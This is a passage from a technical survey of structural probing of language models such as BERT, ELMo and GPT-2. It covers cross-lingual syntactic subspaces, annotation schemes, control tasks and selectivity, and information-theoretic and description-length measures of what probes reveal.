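If the UUAS for subject phrases rises by 20 points at layer 2, by 10 points at layer 5 and not at all elsewhere, the expected layer is (2 × 20 + 5 × 10)/30, or 3. The score peaks at layer 5, but most of the improvement comes earlier. An expected layer is therefore usually lower than the peak layer, and the two should not be compared directly. Kulmizev and colleagues compared them when they contrasted their peak at layers 7 and 8 with Tenney and colleagues' finding that BERT's dependency syntax is centred on layers 5 and 6. The two results may well be compatible.

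The combined vectors also help keep negative improvements out of the formula. If each layer were probed separately, the fall in UUAS at late layers would produce them. A probe on combined vectors can keep using the earlier layers, and Someya and colleagues saw no late fall in the average UUAS.

The experiment used 50,000 single-clause English sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser, and trained each probe with five random seeds. The sentences followed four common patterns, such as a subject, verb and object. For all four patterns in both BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had a higher expected layer than any of the micro-structures, which means that the structure inside phrases becomes decodable before the structure that connects them. In GPT-2 small and medium, the expected layers for the two kinds of structure were close together.

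Someya and colleagues describe BERT's order as bottom-up derivation, but BERT could produce the same result simply by linking nearby words before distant ones, since edges inside a phrase tend to be short. In the example, *The* is next to *concert* and *major* is next to *stir*, while *caused* is three words from *stir*. Comparing micro- and macro-edges of the same linear distance would separate the two explanations. Someya and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may pick up cues from meaning, and that they tested only two English BERT models, apart from supplementary runs on GPT-2.

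### A syntactic subspace shared between languages

Graichen and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed tested English, and 69% tested only English. Chi and colleagues probed multilingual BERT in 11 languages and tested whether a probe trained on one language works on another. The rows of a probe's matrix B define a subspace, the part of the hidden state that the probe uses. If one subspace works for several languages, the model must encode some of their syntax in a similar way.

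| Trees used to train the probe | Average UUAS | Gain over the stronger baseline | Average distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 76.8 | 22.0 | 0.82 |
| Best single other language | 68.5 | 13.7 | 0.78 |
| All ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 | 0.79 |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 19.2 | 0.80 |

A probe trained without any trees from the test language still achieves about 70% of the gain over the baseline that a probe trained on that language achieves. The comparison is strict because the baseline probes were trained on the test language, using hidden states from a partly randomised model. Transfer also makes it less likely that the probe has memorised which words go together, since most words in the test language are new to it.

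The figures for the best single language are slightly optimistic because Chi and colleagues chose that language after seeing the results. Transfer varies considerably between languages. For Spanish, the best other language gave a UUAS of 75.8, less than four points below a probe trained on Spanish. For Chinese, it gave 51.1, which is 15 points below a probe trained on Chinese and only 6.9 above the baseline. The loss for English was also almost 15 points. So the languages share part of a subspace, but each language's own probe adds something that the shared part lacks.

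Chi and colleagues also measured the overlap directly, using the angles between languages' subspaces. A small angle means that two subspaces point in similar directions within the hidden states. For each test language, they ranked the other languages by this angle and by how well their probes transferred. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 when transfer was measured by UUAS and 0.82 when it was measured by the distance correlation, so languages with the closest subspaces tend to transfer best.

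A further test used French adjectives, which can come before or after the noun. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first, such as English and German, recovered 84% of French adjective-noun edges with the adjective first and 86% of those with the noun first. Probes trained on languages with the opposite order recovered 87% and 88%. The probes had therefore not learned a fixed order, but this result doesn't require much abstraction. UUAS ignores direction, and an adjective is usually close to its noun in either order, so a probe could do well on both orders by placing nearby adjectives and nouns together.

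Chi and colleagues then subtracted each dependent's mapped vector from its head's and plotted the differences in two dimensions. The points formed clusters that largely agreed with the relation types in Universal Dependencies, and French subjects clustered with English subjects, although the probe had been trained only on English trees without relation labels. Some of this clustering may reflect parts of speech, as Diego-Simón and colleagues later suggested for the angles between raw hidden states.

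The annotation scheme may also help probes transfer between languages. Universal Dependencies links content words directly so that its trees will be similar in languages that express the same relation differently, such as with a preposition in English and a case ending in Finnish. This similarity should make it easier for one probe to serve both languages. Repeating the transfer experiment with another scheme would show how much of the shared subspace depends on the annotation.

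### How the treebank determines which syntax a probe can find

A structural probe learns its target from a treebank, so its score measures how well the hidden states match one particular analysis. It doesn't measure anything the trees leave out. Dependency distances, for example, don't record which noun a pronoun refers to or how far a negation's effect extends. Graichen and colleagues found that research in general has concentrated on formal matters such as agreement, parts of speech and tree structure, and much less on topics closer to meaning, such as pronoun reference, negation and ellipsis.

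Kulmizev and colleagues compared two schemes for annotating the same sentences. Universal Dependencies (UD) makes content words the heads, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) makes many function words heads. In *the dog has chased the cat from the room*, the root is *chased* in UD and *has* in SUD. UD attaches *room* directly to *chased*, whereas SUD attaches *room* to *from* and *from* to *chased*. SUD trees are therefore taller. Across the 13 treebanks in the study, the longest path from the root to a word averages 5.9 edges in SUD and 4.2 in UD.

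They trained distance and depth probes on multilingual BERT and on a separate ELMo model for each of the 13 languages. To get directed trees that they could score by UAS, they took the word with the smallest predicted depth as the root and allowed edges only from shallower to deeper words. They then chose the tree with the lowest total distance under these constraints.

On average, the UD probes scored higher than the SUD probes for both models. The lead on multilingual BERT was three points at layer 7 and four points on the weighted average of layers. In Italian and Japanese it exceeded ten points at the best layers. The SUD probes tended to score higher in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, mainly in the first four and last two layers, and neither scheme had a clear advantage in Korean. Cutting every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, left the difference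 between the schemes almost unchanged.

Tree height explains much of the UD probe's lead over the SUD probe, so the lead is not strong evidence that BERT organises sentences around content words. Across languages, the size of the lead has a correlation of 0.82 with how much SUD increases average tree height. SUD raises the average from 4.4 to 8.2 in Japanese, but only from 3.9 to 4.1 in Korean. Taller trees may be harder for the probes to fit because they contain longer paths and greater depths.

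To check whether SUD is harder to parse in general, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers that also adjusted BERT's weights. The parsers reached a UAS of 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, not a statistically significant difference. This rules out the idea that SUD trees are inherently harder to learn. It doesn't show whether the probes' higher scores for UD come from BERT's hidden states or from the way the probes work, since a parser can succeed without fitting any distances. Training probes for both schemes on an untrained network would help separate these explanations, because a higher score for UD there could not come from anything BERT had learned.

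### Testing for structure outside the treebank

Chen and Chin trained probes on UD and then compared sentences designed to keep the UD distance between two words the same. If the distance predicted by the probe changes, the hidden states may contain structure that the treebank does not record.

The structure they had in mind comes from the Minimalist Program, a theory of grammar developed by Noam Chomsky. In this theory, a speaker's grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can't reach most of its contents. In English, the phases are the full clause and a verb phrase that includes the verb's subject. A question word such as *what* starts next to its verb and moves to the front of the sentence, crossing the boundary of each phase on the way.

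Chen and Chin generated 1,000 sets of three questions, one for each type of embedded clause. They measured the probe distance between the embedded subject and its verb (*him* and *eat*, or *he* and *ate*) and between *what* and the embedded subject. The table compares the other two clause types with the bare one.

| Embedded clause | Example | Phase boundaries crossed | Subject to verb | *What* to subject |
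|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | *What did she see him eat?* | 1 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Infinitival | *What did she expect him to eat?* | 2 | Longer in all 13 models | Longer in 10 of 13 models |
| Finite | *What did she think he ate?* | 3 | Shorter in all 13 models | Longer in all 13 models |

The main finding is that two changes in the column for subject and verb have opposite signs. Both signs held at most layers in every model. The changes were modest, about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with baseline distances of about 2 to 3.

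Chen and Chin suggest that words inside the same completed phase are represented more closely together. This would explain why the probe distance between subject and verb is longer in the infinitival clause than in the bare clause, but shorter in the finite clause. In the infinitival clause, a phase boundary separates the two words. The finite clause contains the same boundary, but it also encloses both words in a further phase, which draws them together. Linear distance can't explain both differences. The word *to* separates subject and verb in the infinitival clause, which could lengthen the probe distance there, but the two words are adjacent in both the bare and the finite clause. A rule that more structure means more distance can't explain both either, because it would never shorten the distance in the finite clause.

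This explanation requires more than phase theory, which covers grammatical operations, not distances between vectors. In the finite clause, the two proposed effects also work against each other, and the theory doesn't determine which is stronger, so the account could have fitted a longer distance as well as the shorter one observed.

The main verbs differ between conditions, so Chen and Chin ran a control with *expect* in both, comparing *What did she expect he ate?* with *What did she expect him to eat?* The infinitival distance still exceeded the finite one in all 13 models, but in four models the typical finite distance was no longer below that of the bare clause. The difference between infinitival and finite clauses is therefore more robust than the finding that they differ from the bare clause in opposite directions.

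Chen and Chin also replaced the hidden state of a question's main verb, while the model processed the question, with the state of a verb that takes the other clause type. For example, they put the state for *think* into the question with *expect him to eat*. The words stayed the same, so any change in the probe distances had to come from the inserted state. The phase account predicts that this swap increases the distance between *what* and the subject and decreases the distance between the subject and the verb, and that the reverse swap does the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. Swaps between verbs that take the same clause type had smaller effects with no consistent direction. In two models, the distance between *what* and the subject changed in the wrong direction in both swaps. In three others, the distance between the subject and the verb did so in one swap. Chen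 and Chin have no explanation for these exceptions.

The intervention shows that the main verb's hidden state influences how the model represents the clause after it, but not that this influence takes the form of phases. Because the outcome is a probe distance, the intervention also doesn't show that the model uses the structure to predict words.

The trees used for training may offer a simpler explanation. Chen and Chin used an automatic parser to confirm that the dependency distances were constant, but the parser's scheme is not UD. They also describe *him* after *want*, *allow* and *need* as the object of the main verb, which would put *him* two edges from *eat*, with the main verb in between. If the English Web Treebank annotates both the infinitival and the bare clauses this way, only the finite clause has its subject and verb one edge apart. The probe would then have learned to predict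 a shorter distance there, and the extra word *to* could explain why the infinitival distance is the longest.

This alternative fails for the other pair of words. It would put *what* three edges from *him* in the infinitival question and two from *he* in the finite one, but the probes placed *what* further from the subject in the finite question. Still, the opposite signs are the study's central evidence, and counting how the training treebank annotates these constructions would show whether they really lie outside what the probe was taught.

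## Testing whether the probe itself has learned the task

The capacity objection is that a probe may learn to parse from its training trees and use the hidden states only as a record of the words and their order. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues more generally that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a vector that preserves everything in the input.

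Chen and colleagues' probe with a recurrent layer recovered most of the tree edges even from context-free vectors, which shows that a probe can learn the task itself. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained network. They can also use Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which measure how well a probe can learn answers that the language model cannot have learned from text.

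### Control tasks

A control task keeps the inputs and possible outputs of a linguistic task but replaces the correct answers with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with probabilities matching the tags' real frequencies. If *cat* gets the tag "verb", it keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label of each word. Even a probe that memorises perfectly has to guess the labels of words missing from the training data, which limits control accuracy to a little below 100%.

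For dependency edges, the linguistic task is to choose each word's head from the words in the sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. They used rules because a fixed random head would be missing from most sentences. Suppose that in *The cat chased mice*, the rule for *The* is "last word", the rule for *cat* is "itself", and the rule for the other two is "first word". Then *The* attaches to *mice*, *cat* to itself, and *chased* and *mice* to *The*. These attachments don't form a tree, but the linguistic task doesn't require one either, because Hewitt and Liang scored each word separately.

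Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, using the Penn Treebank. Their linear tagging probe multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each tag. Their bilinear edge probe scores word j as the head of word i by computing hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a learned matrix. The multilayer probes add one or two non-linear hidden layers of 1,000 units. The last two columns of the table give results for settings Hewitt and Liang picked for high selectivity.

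| Task and probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Accuracy, tuned | Selectivity, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 | 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 | 16.6 |
| Edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 | 7.9 |
| Edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 | 6.2 |

With the default settings, the two tagging probes are almost equally accurate, but the multilayer probe learns random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. In edge prediction, the multilayer probe beats the bilinear probe by 3.3 points. However, it does slightly better on random rules than on real syntax, so its advantage may come from its own capacity.

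After tuning, the most accurate edge probe was still a multilayer one, with two hidden layers. It reached 92.8% accuracy and a selectivity of 3.0. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo contains some information about trees that a bilinear function cannot extract, and that researchers may sometimes want a multilayer probe despite its low selectivity.

### Restricting the probe

Methods that made probes more selective on one task often failed on the other. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the tagging probe's accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, because memorising random labels takes more examples than learning real tags, but the smaller training set made edge probes much less accurate. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked especially well for edge probes.

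Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time. It slightly lowered the selectivity of the multilayer tagging probes but raised that of the bilinear edge probe from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 in the table. Every method that helped did so only in a narrow range of settings, so a researcher who wants a selective multilayer probe has to search for the right settings.

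Control tasks also complicate comparisons between layers. A linear tagging probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can rely more on what it has memorised about each word. If so, the higher accuracy does not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

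Later studies have used selectivity to check a probe before relying on it. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) used a multilayer probe on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It averaged 96% on tagging and 63% on the control task. The 33-point difference matches the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang's most selective linear probe, but Starace and colleagues used 17 tags instead of 45 and trained the control probe for only as many steps as the tagging probe. Selectivity depends on such choices, so no single value can serve as the threshold for accepting a probe.

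### What control accuracy measures

If control accuracy measures only the probe's capacity, it should not depend on which hidden states the probe receives. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by training probes on a tagging control task, first with hidden states from GPT-2 small and then with hidden states from the same network with random weights. They also tested their own method, which trains 200 vectors placed before the sentence so that the frozen model predicts the label itself, without a separate classifier.

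| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Tagging accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Tagging accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 | 89.56 | 38.84 |
| Multilayer probe | 69.58 | 45.71 | 94.01 | 47.89 |
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 | 94.28 | 13.14 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. This is probably because a probe must identify a word before it can output the word's random label, and training may make words easier to identify. Prompting's 74.48% on the control task therefore doesn't show that the method memorised the labels without help from GPT-2.

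The two checks also give different results for which method learns the most by itself. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80 points. But on the random network its accuracy is barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the multilayer probe reaches 47.89%. Unlike the ordinary probes, prompting trains vectors that change how GPT-2 processes the sentence, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent this from working. The ordinary probes' control accuracy also fell, though, by 13 and 24 points.

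Low selectivity can mean either that the probe has a lot of capacity or that the hidden states identify words clearly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also treat low selectivity as inconclusive in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. They still recommend reporting control-task results, along with using the simplest adequate probe and repeating the experiment with other random seeds and data splits.

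Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the design of the control task. In English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. Tagging such words requires context, whereas a lookup table solves the control task perfectly for every word in the training data. They also saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since speakers have to memorise words too.

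Hewitt and Liang found that a multilayer tagging probe often labelled singular names ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, as plural. A linear probe did this much less. They suspected that the multilayer probe was combining separate signs of "plural" and "name" into a distinction of its own, which would misrepresent ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more complex probes are more accurate overall, so they should mislead researchers less often.

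For structural probes, control tasks of this kind have another limitation: they measure how well a probe memorises a fact about each word, but the capacity objection is about learning to parse, which requires combining words. A closer control would generate random trees by a consistent rule. For example, each word in the vocabulary could get a random rank. The highest-ranked word in a sentence would be the root, the highest-ranked word on each side of it would attach to it, and the same rule would repeat within each side. If the ranks of *The cat chased mice* were 3, 1, 4 and 2, *The* and *mice* would attach to *chased*, and *cat* would attach to *The*. Like real trees, these trees would depend on the words and their order, but no language model could have learned the ranks from text.

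### Hidden states contain no more information than the text

Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the question behind control tasks, which is whether the hidden states encode the structure or the probe has learned the task. They called this a false dichotomy. Their argument starts from mutual information, which they considered the natural measure of what hidden states reveal. Let S be a sentence, R its hidden states and T its syntactic analysis. The mutual information between T and R is

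I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the analysis, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot add information. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

A frozen model always computes the same hidden states from the same sentence, so R is a function of S. By the inequality, I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R), which means that the hidden states have no more information about the analysis than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce exactly the same hidden states, then it is possible in principle to work back from R to S. In that case S is also a function of R, and I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S). Together, the two inequalities give

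I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The assumption that no two sentences share the same hidden states is mild if one ignores the limited precision of computers, as Pimentel and colleagues did. There are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, so an exact match is extremely unlikely.

Pimentel and colleagues stated the result for labels of single words, but the proof works for any T, so the result also holds for trees. The proof doesn't require a trained network either. Under the same assumption, BERT, a network with random weights and the plain text all contain the same information about the tree. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score on all three, and that score would describe the language rather than the model. They concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, because its estimate comes closest to the true amount of information.

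The argument still applies when a probe is limited to two words at a time, because each of BERT's hidden states depends on the whole sentence and could in principle identify every word in it. In a left-to-right model, a hidden state can identify only the words up to its own position.

If hidden states cannot contain more information about syntax than the text, then "the model encodes syntax" can mean that the model has made that information easier to extract, but not that it has added any.

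### Measured gains over context-free vectors

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much more information their probes could extract from multilingual BERT than from fastText's context-free word vectors. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. They tested 11 languages on tagging and on naming the relation between a word and its head, with the head given. The table shows the results for four of the languages.

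| Language | Gain on tagging (bits) | Gain on relations (bits) | Uncertainty about relations with fastText (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.05 | 1.17 |

BERT gave a gain on tagging in only five of the 11 languages, but it gave one on relations in all 11. The gain on relations ranged from 1.2% of the total uncertainty in Turkish to 12.2% in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

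These percentages make the gains look small because knowing the words already removes most of the uncertainty. The total uncertainty about English relations is 4.48 bits. FastText leaves 1.00 bits and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText leaves. FastText vectors are also trained on text, so they encode more than the identity of each word. Compared with vectors that only identify the word, BERT's gain in English is 0.89 bits.

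The negative gains conflict with the theory, which says that a hidden state has at least as much information as the word it represents. Pimentel and colleagues explained them by the limited training data, which leaves both probes short of perfect. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) restates their formula for the error in the estimated gain:

error = KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p_c ‖ q_c)

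The first term measures how far the probe on hidden states falls short of the best possible predictions, and the second does the same for the probe on context-free vectors. The error is small when both probes fall short by about the same amount. For Turkish tagging, the estimated gain is −0.13 bits, but the true gain cannot be negative, so the probe on BERT must fall short by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText.

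Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that even the best probes they could train therefore partly measured how hard the information was to extract, and they urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted that hidden states contain no more information than the text, but concluded that probes shouldn't estimate mutual information. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because anyone with unlimited computing power could break the code, but the decrypted version is far more useful. A language model can similarly make the information in a sentence easier to use, and mutual information doesn't measure that improvement.

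They instead used 𝒱-information, which counts only what a chosen family of probes, 𝒱, can extract. The uncertainty about a property Y that remains after seeing R is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach:

H_𝒱(Y | R) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[R](Y)]

where f[R](Y) is the probability that probe f gives to the correct answer. The usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

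I_𝒱(R → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | R)

If the probe family 𝒱 contains every possible function, 𝒱-information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase the usable information, as decrypting a message does. Saying that a layer encodes syntax can then mean that probes in 𝒱 predict syntax better from that layer than from the model's input.

The choice of probe family is part of any claim based on probing. Hewitt and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property, and give the structural probe as an example. They deliberately did not say which family is correct. Linear and multilayer probes may rank two of the model's layers differently, and both rankings can be right.

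### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's score can hide what a layer encodes. Suppose the word alone determines the tag for 90 words out of 100, and a layer encodes the tag only for the other 10. A baseline probe on the word gets 90 right, while a probe on the layer gets 10 right, plus a few by chance. The subtraction makes the layer look far worse than the baseline, even though the layer encodes the tags that the baseline lacks.

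Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the context-free vector joined to the hidden state, and the other receives the same vector joined to zeros. The difference between their scores measures what the hidden state adds to the baseline.

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo and RoBERTa with linear probes. The table gives the results for ELMo in bits.

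| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Relation to head | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

For part of speech, conditional probing removes half of the difference between the layers. Most of what the second layer had lost was information that the word itself already provides. In RoBERTa, too, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers, whereas conditional probing showed that the part contributed by context persists into much deeper layers. For relations to the head, conditioning narrowed the differences between layers in both models but did not remove them.

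The method would also work with a distance probe. The matrix B would take each word's context-free vector joined to its hidden state, and the baseline probe would take the same vector with zeros in place of the hidden state. If the last layers lose more information about the words than about the tree, part of the fall in UUAS across those layers might disappear. Using an untrained network's hidden states as the baseline would measure what the trained model adds to a record of the surrounding words.

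### Description length

Usable information depends on the best probe in the family and ignores how much data it takes to find that probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that takes this amount into account. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she needs to send him the labels. She needs few bits if the labels follow a pattern that is easy to find in the hidden states.

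In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They repeat this until she has sent everything. With K possible labels and S blocks that end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yₜᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₍ᵢ₊₁₎ | x), for i = 1 to S − 1

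Here pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first tᵢ labels assigns to the labels in the next block, given their hidden states x.

Suppose Alice sends 1,000 binary labels in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The table compares two layers of a model.

| Block | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, cost | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
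| 101–400 | 0.5 | 150 | 0.9 | 270 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | 370 | | 490 |

Sending all the labels uncompressed would take 1,000 bits. The probes for layers A and B do equally well on the last block, and their accuracy may be identical, but the pattern appears sooner in layer A. There, 100 examples halve the bits needed to send the next block's labels, while in layer B they reduce them by only a tenth.

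Voita and Titov applied minimum description length probing to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Such a probe has low selectivity, meaning that it is not much more accurate on the real task than on the control.

| ELMo vectors | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Tagging length (kilobits) | Control length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
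| Context-free | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real tags and random labels are less than six points apart, but the random labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. On the context-free vectors, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the real tags still take fewer bits. Real tags follow patterns that a probe can find from relatively few words, whereas it has to learn each random label separately.

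Voita and Titov found that description length varied much less than accuracy across ten probe sizes, so using it removes the need to search for a selective probe. They also tested a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights along with the labels, so a complicated probe takes more bits. It gave similar results to the online code, which is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

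Description length still depends on the family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues pointed out, and on the training procedure and the block boundaries. It also combines final accuracy and speed of learning in one number, so the loss for each block is worth reporting too.

A distance probe needs an extra step because it predicts distances rather than probabilities. One option is to give each possible tree a probability proportional to exp(−c × its total predicted length), with the constant c fitted to the training data. The code length of a sentence's true tree is then −log₂ of that tree's probability. An 11-word sentence has 11⁹ possible trees, so encoding its tree without compression takes about 31 bits.

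### How far the objection affects the distance probe

A distance probe has much less room to learn parsing than a multilayer probe or a recurrent layer, but being linear doesn't prevent it from memorising. Multiplying out its squared distance gives

‖Bhᵢ‖² + ‖Bhⱼ‖² − 2hᵢᵀBᵀBhⱼ

The last term has the same form as Hewitt and Liang's bilinear score, with BᵀB in place of A. Their bilinear probe reached 82.4% on random rules. The distance probe is more constrained, because BᵀB is symmetric and the same matrix has to fit the distances between all the words. Limisiewicz and Mareček found that the distance probe fitted random trees poorly even in its own training set, which suggests that these constraints matter. The probe is therefore unlikely to memorise whole trees, although it could still learn general rules about words and positions.

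Probing an untrained network tests whether the probe has learned such rules. Hewitt and Manning's probe recovered more than half of the edges from an untrained network, so the capacity objection can account for much of the raw score. It can explain the gap between trained and untrained networks only if training makes words and positions easier for the probe to extract.

For recurrent networks, the evidence is against this. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for the bilinear edge probe, from a different run than the one above.

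| Vectors | Accuracy on real edges | Accuracy on random rules |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 | 83.0 |

Training ELMo raised the probe's accuracy on real edges by almost ten points and slightly lowered its accuracy on random rules. If the probe had improved because words were easier to identify from the hidden states, both accuracies should have risen.

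For transformers, the answer is less clear, because Li and colleagues found that control accuracy was higher on the trained GPT-2 than on an untrained network with random word vectors and random layers. Chi and colleagues found a large gap between a trained network and a baseline that kept the trained word vectors, so better word vectors alone can't explain the gap. But trained layers may preserve those vectors better than random layers. A study of a transformer should therefore run the control task on both the trained and the untrained network, and check whether the gap between them is larger on real trees than on random ones.

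The information-theoretic argument affects how to interpret the gap between the trained and untrained networks more than it weakens the evidence. If both networks preserve the sentence, they contain the same information about its tree, so the gap must come from how easily the probe can extract that information. The result therefore supports the claim that training on text makes trees easier for a linear distance probe to extract, given a treebank of that size, but not the claim that the trained network contains syntactic information the untrained one lacks.

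### A control for a known confound

Giving each word a random label tests whether a probe can succeed by memorising words. Researchers who suspect a different shortcut can design a control for it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into a run in which the model answers directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained linear probes to predict from the hidden state whether the answer would be correct.

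Hidden states from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating how far along a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this shortcut. The first gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real outcomes among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any link between the outcomes and individual states.

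On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an average score of 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their scores on the two controls were 0.615 and 0.552. Across 25 tasks and two models, all 50 probes beat the control with shuffled outcomes, although the smallest margin was 0.042. Position therefore explains a small part of the average result, but perhaps most of the weakest probe's result.

The same design could test whether a distance probe relies on word order. The control would shuffle tree distances among word pairs with the same linear distance. A probe trained on the shuffled distances could learn only how tree distance varies with linear distance. Shuffled distances don't form trees, so the comparison would have to use the distance correlation instead of UUAS.

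## Testing whether the probe reads syntax or cues that go with it

A probe with limited capacity can still read simple cues. In ordinary text, words that share a tree edge tend to be close together, related in meaning (*dog* and *bark*), and from classes that go together (articles and nouns). A probe could combine these cues into a fairly good tree even if the model never computed the structure of any sentence.

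In most treebank sentences, these cues are consistent with the correct tree, so training does not favor a probe that reads syntax over one that reads the cues. To tell which the probe reads, researchers test the trained probe on sentences in which a cue is missing or suggests the wrong tree.

### Sentences made of invented words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell removed meaning as a cue by using sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which puts invented words into English grammar. They added regular English endings to one-syllable invented words that look plausible in English, which gave 1,361 forms. Many forms can fill more than one role (a form in *-s* could be a plural noun or a verb), so there were 2,377 combinations of form and role.

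They then replaced words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with invented words of the same grammatical type, wherever they had one. *The child admires birds*, for example, might become *The plick sproves glunds*. Function words such as *the* and *of* stayed the same, as did each sentence's syntax tree. They trained the probes only on ordinary sentences. If the probes relied on syntax alone, they should have scored equally well on both versions.

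Maudslay and Cotterell tested 24-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and all three scored lower on the invented words. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points, but all three models stayed above the baselines. BERT still led context-free vectors combined with word positions by 20.4 points.

For the original structural probe, they reported the distance correlation. One of their baselines, a majority tree, ignores the words and joins the positions most often joined in training sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 ended at 0.580, just below the left-to-right chain at 0.584.

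The percentages make the effect on BERT and RoBERTa look larger than it is. The majority tree scores the same on both versions of the test, so the correlations fell by only 0.041 and 0.057. The leads over the majority tree were already small because it does well, and Maudslay and Cotterell considered its strong performance a warning in itself. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can gain by learning the usual shapes. Adding directions and relation labels raises the number of possible trees to more than a billion.

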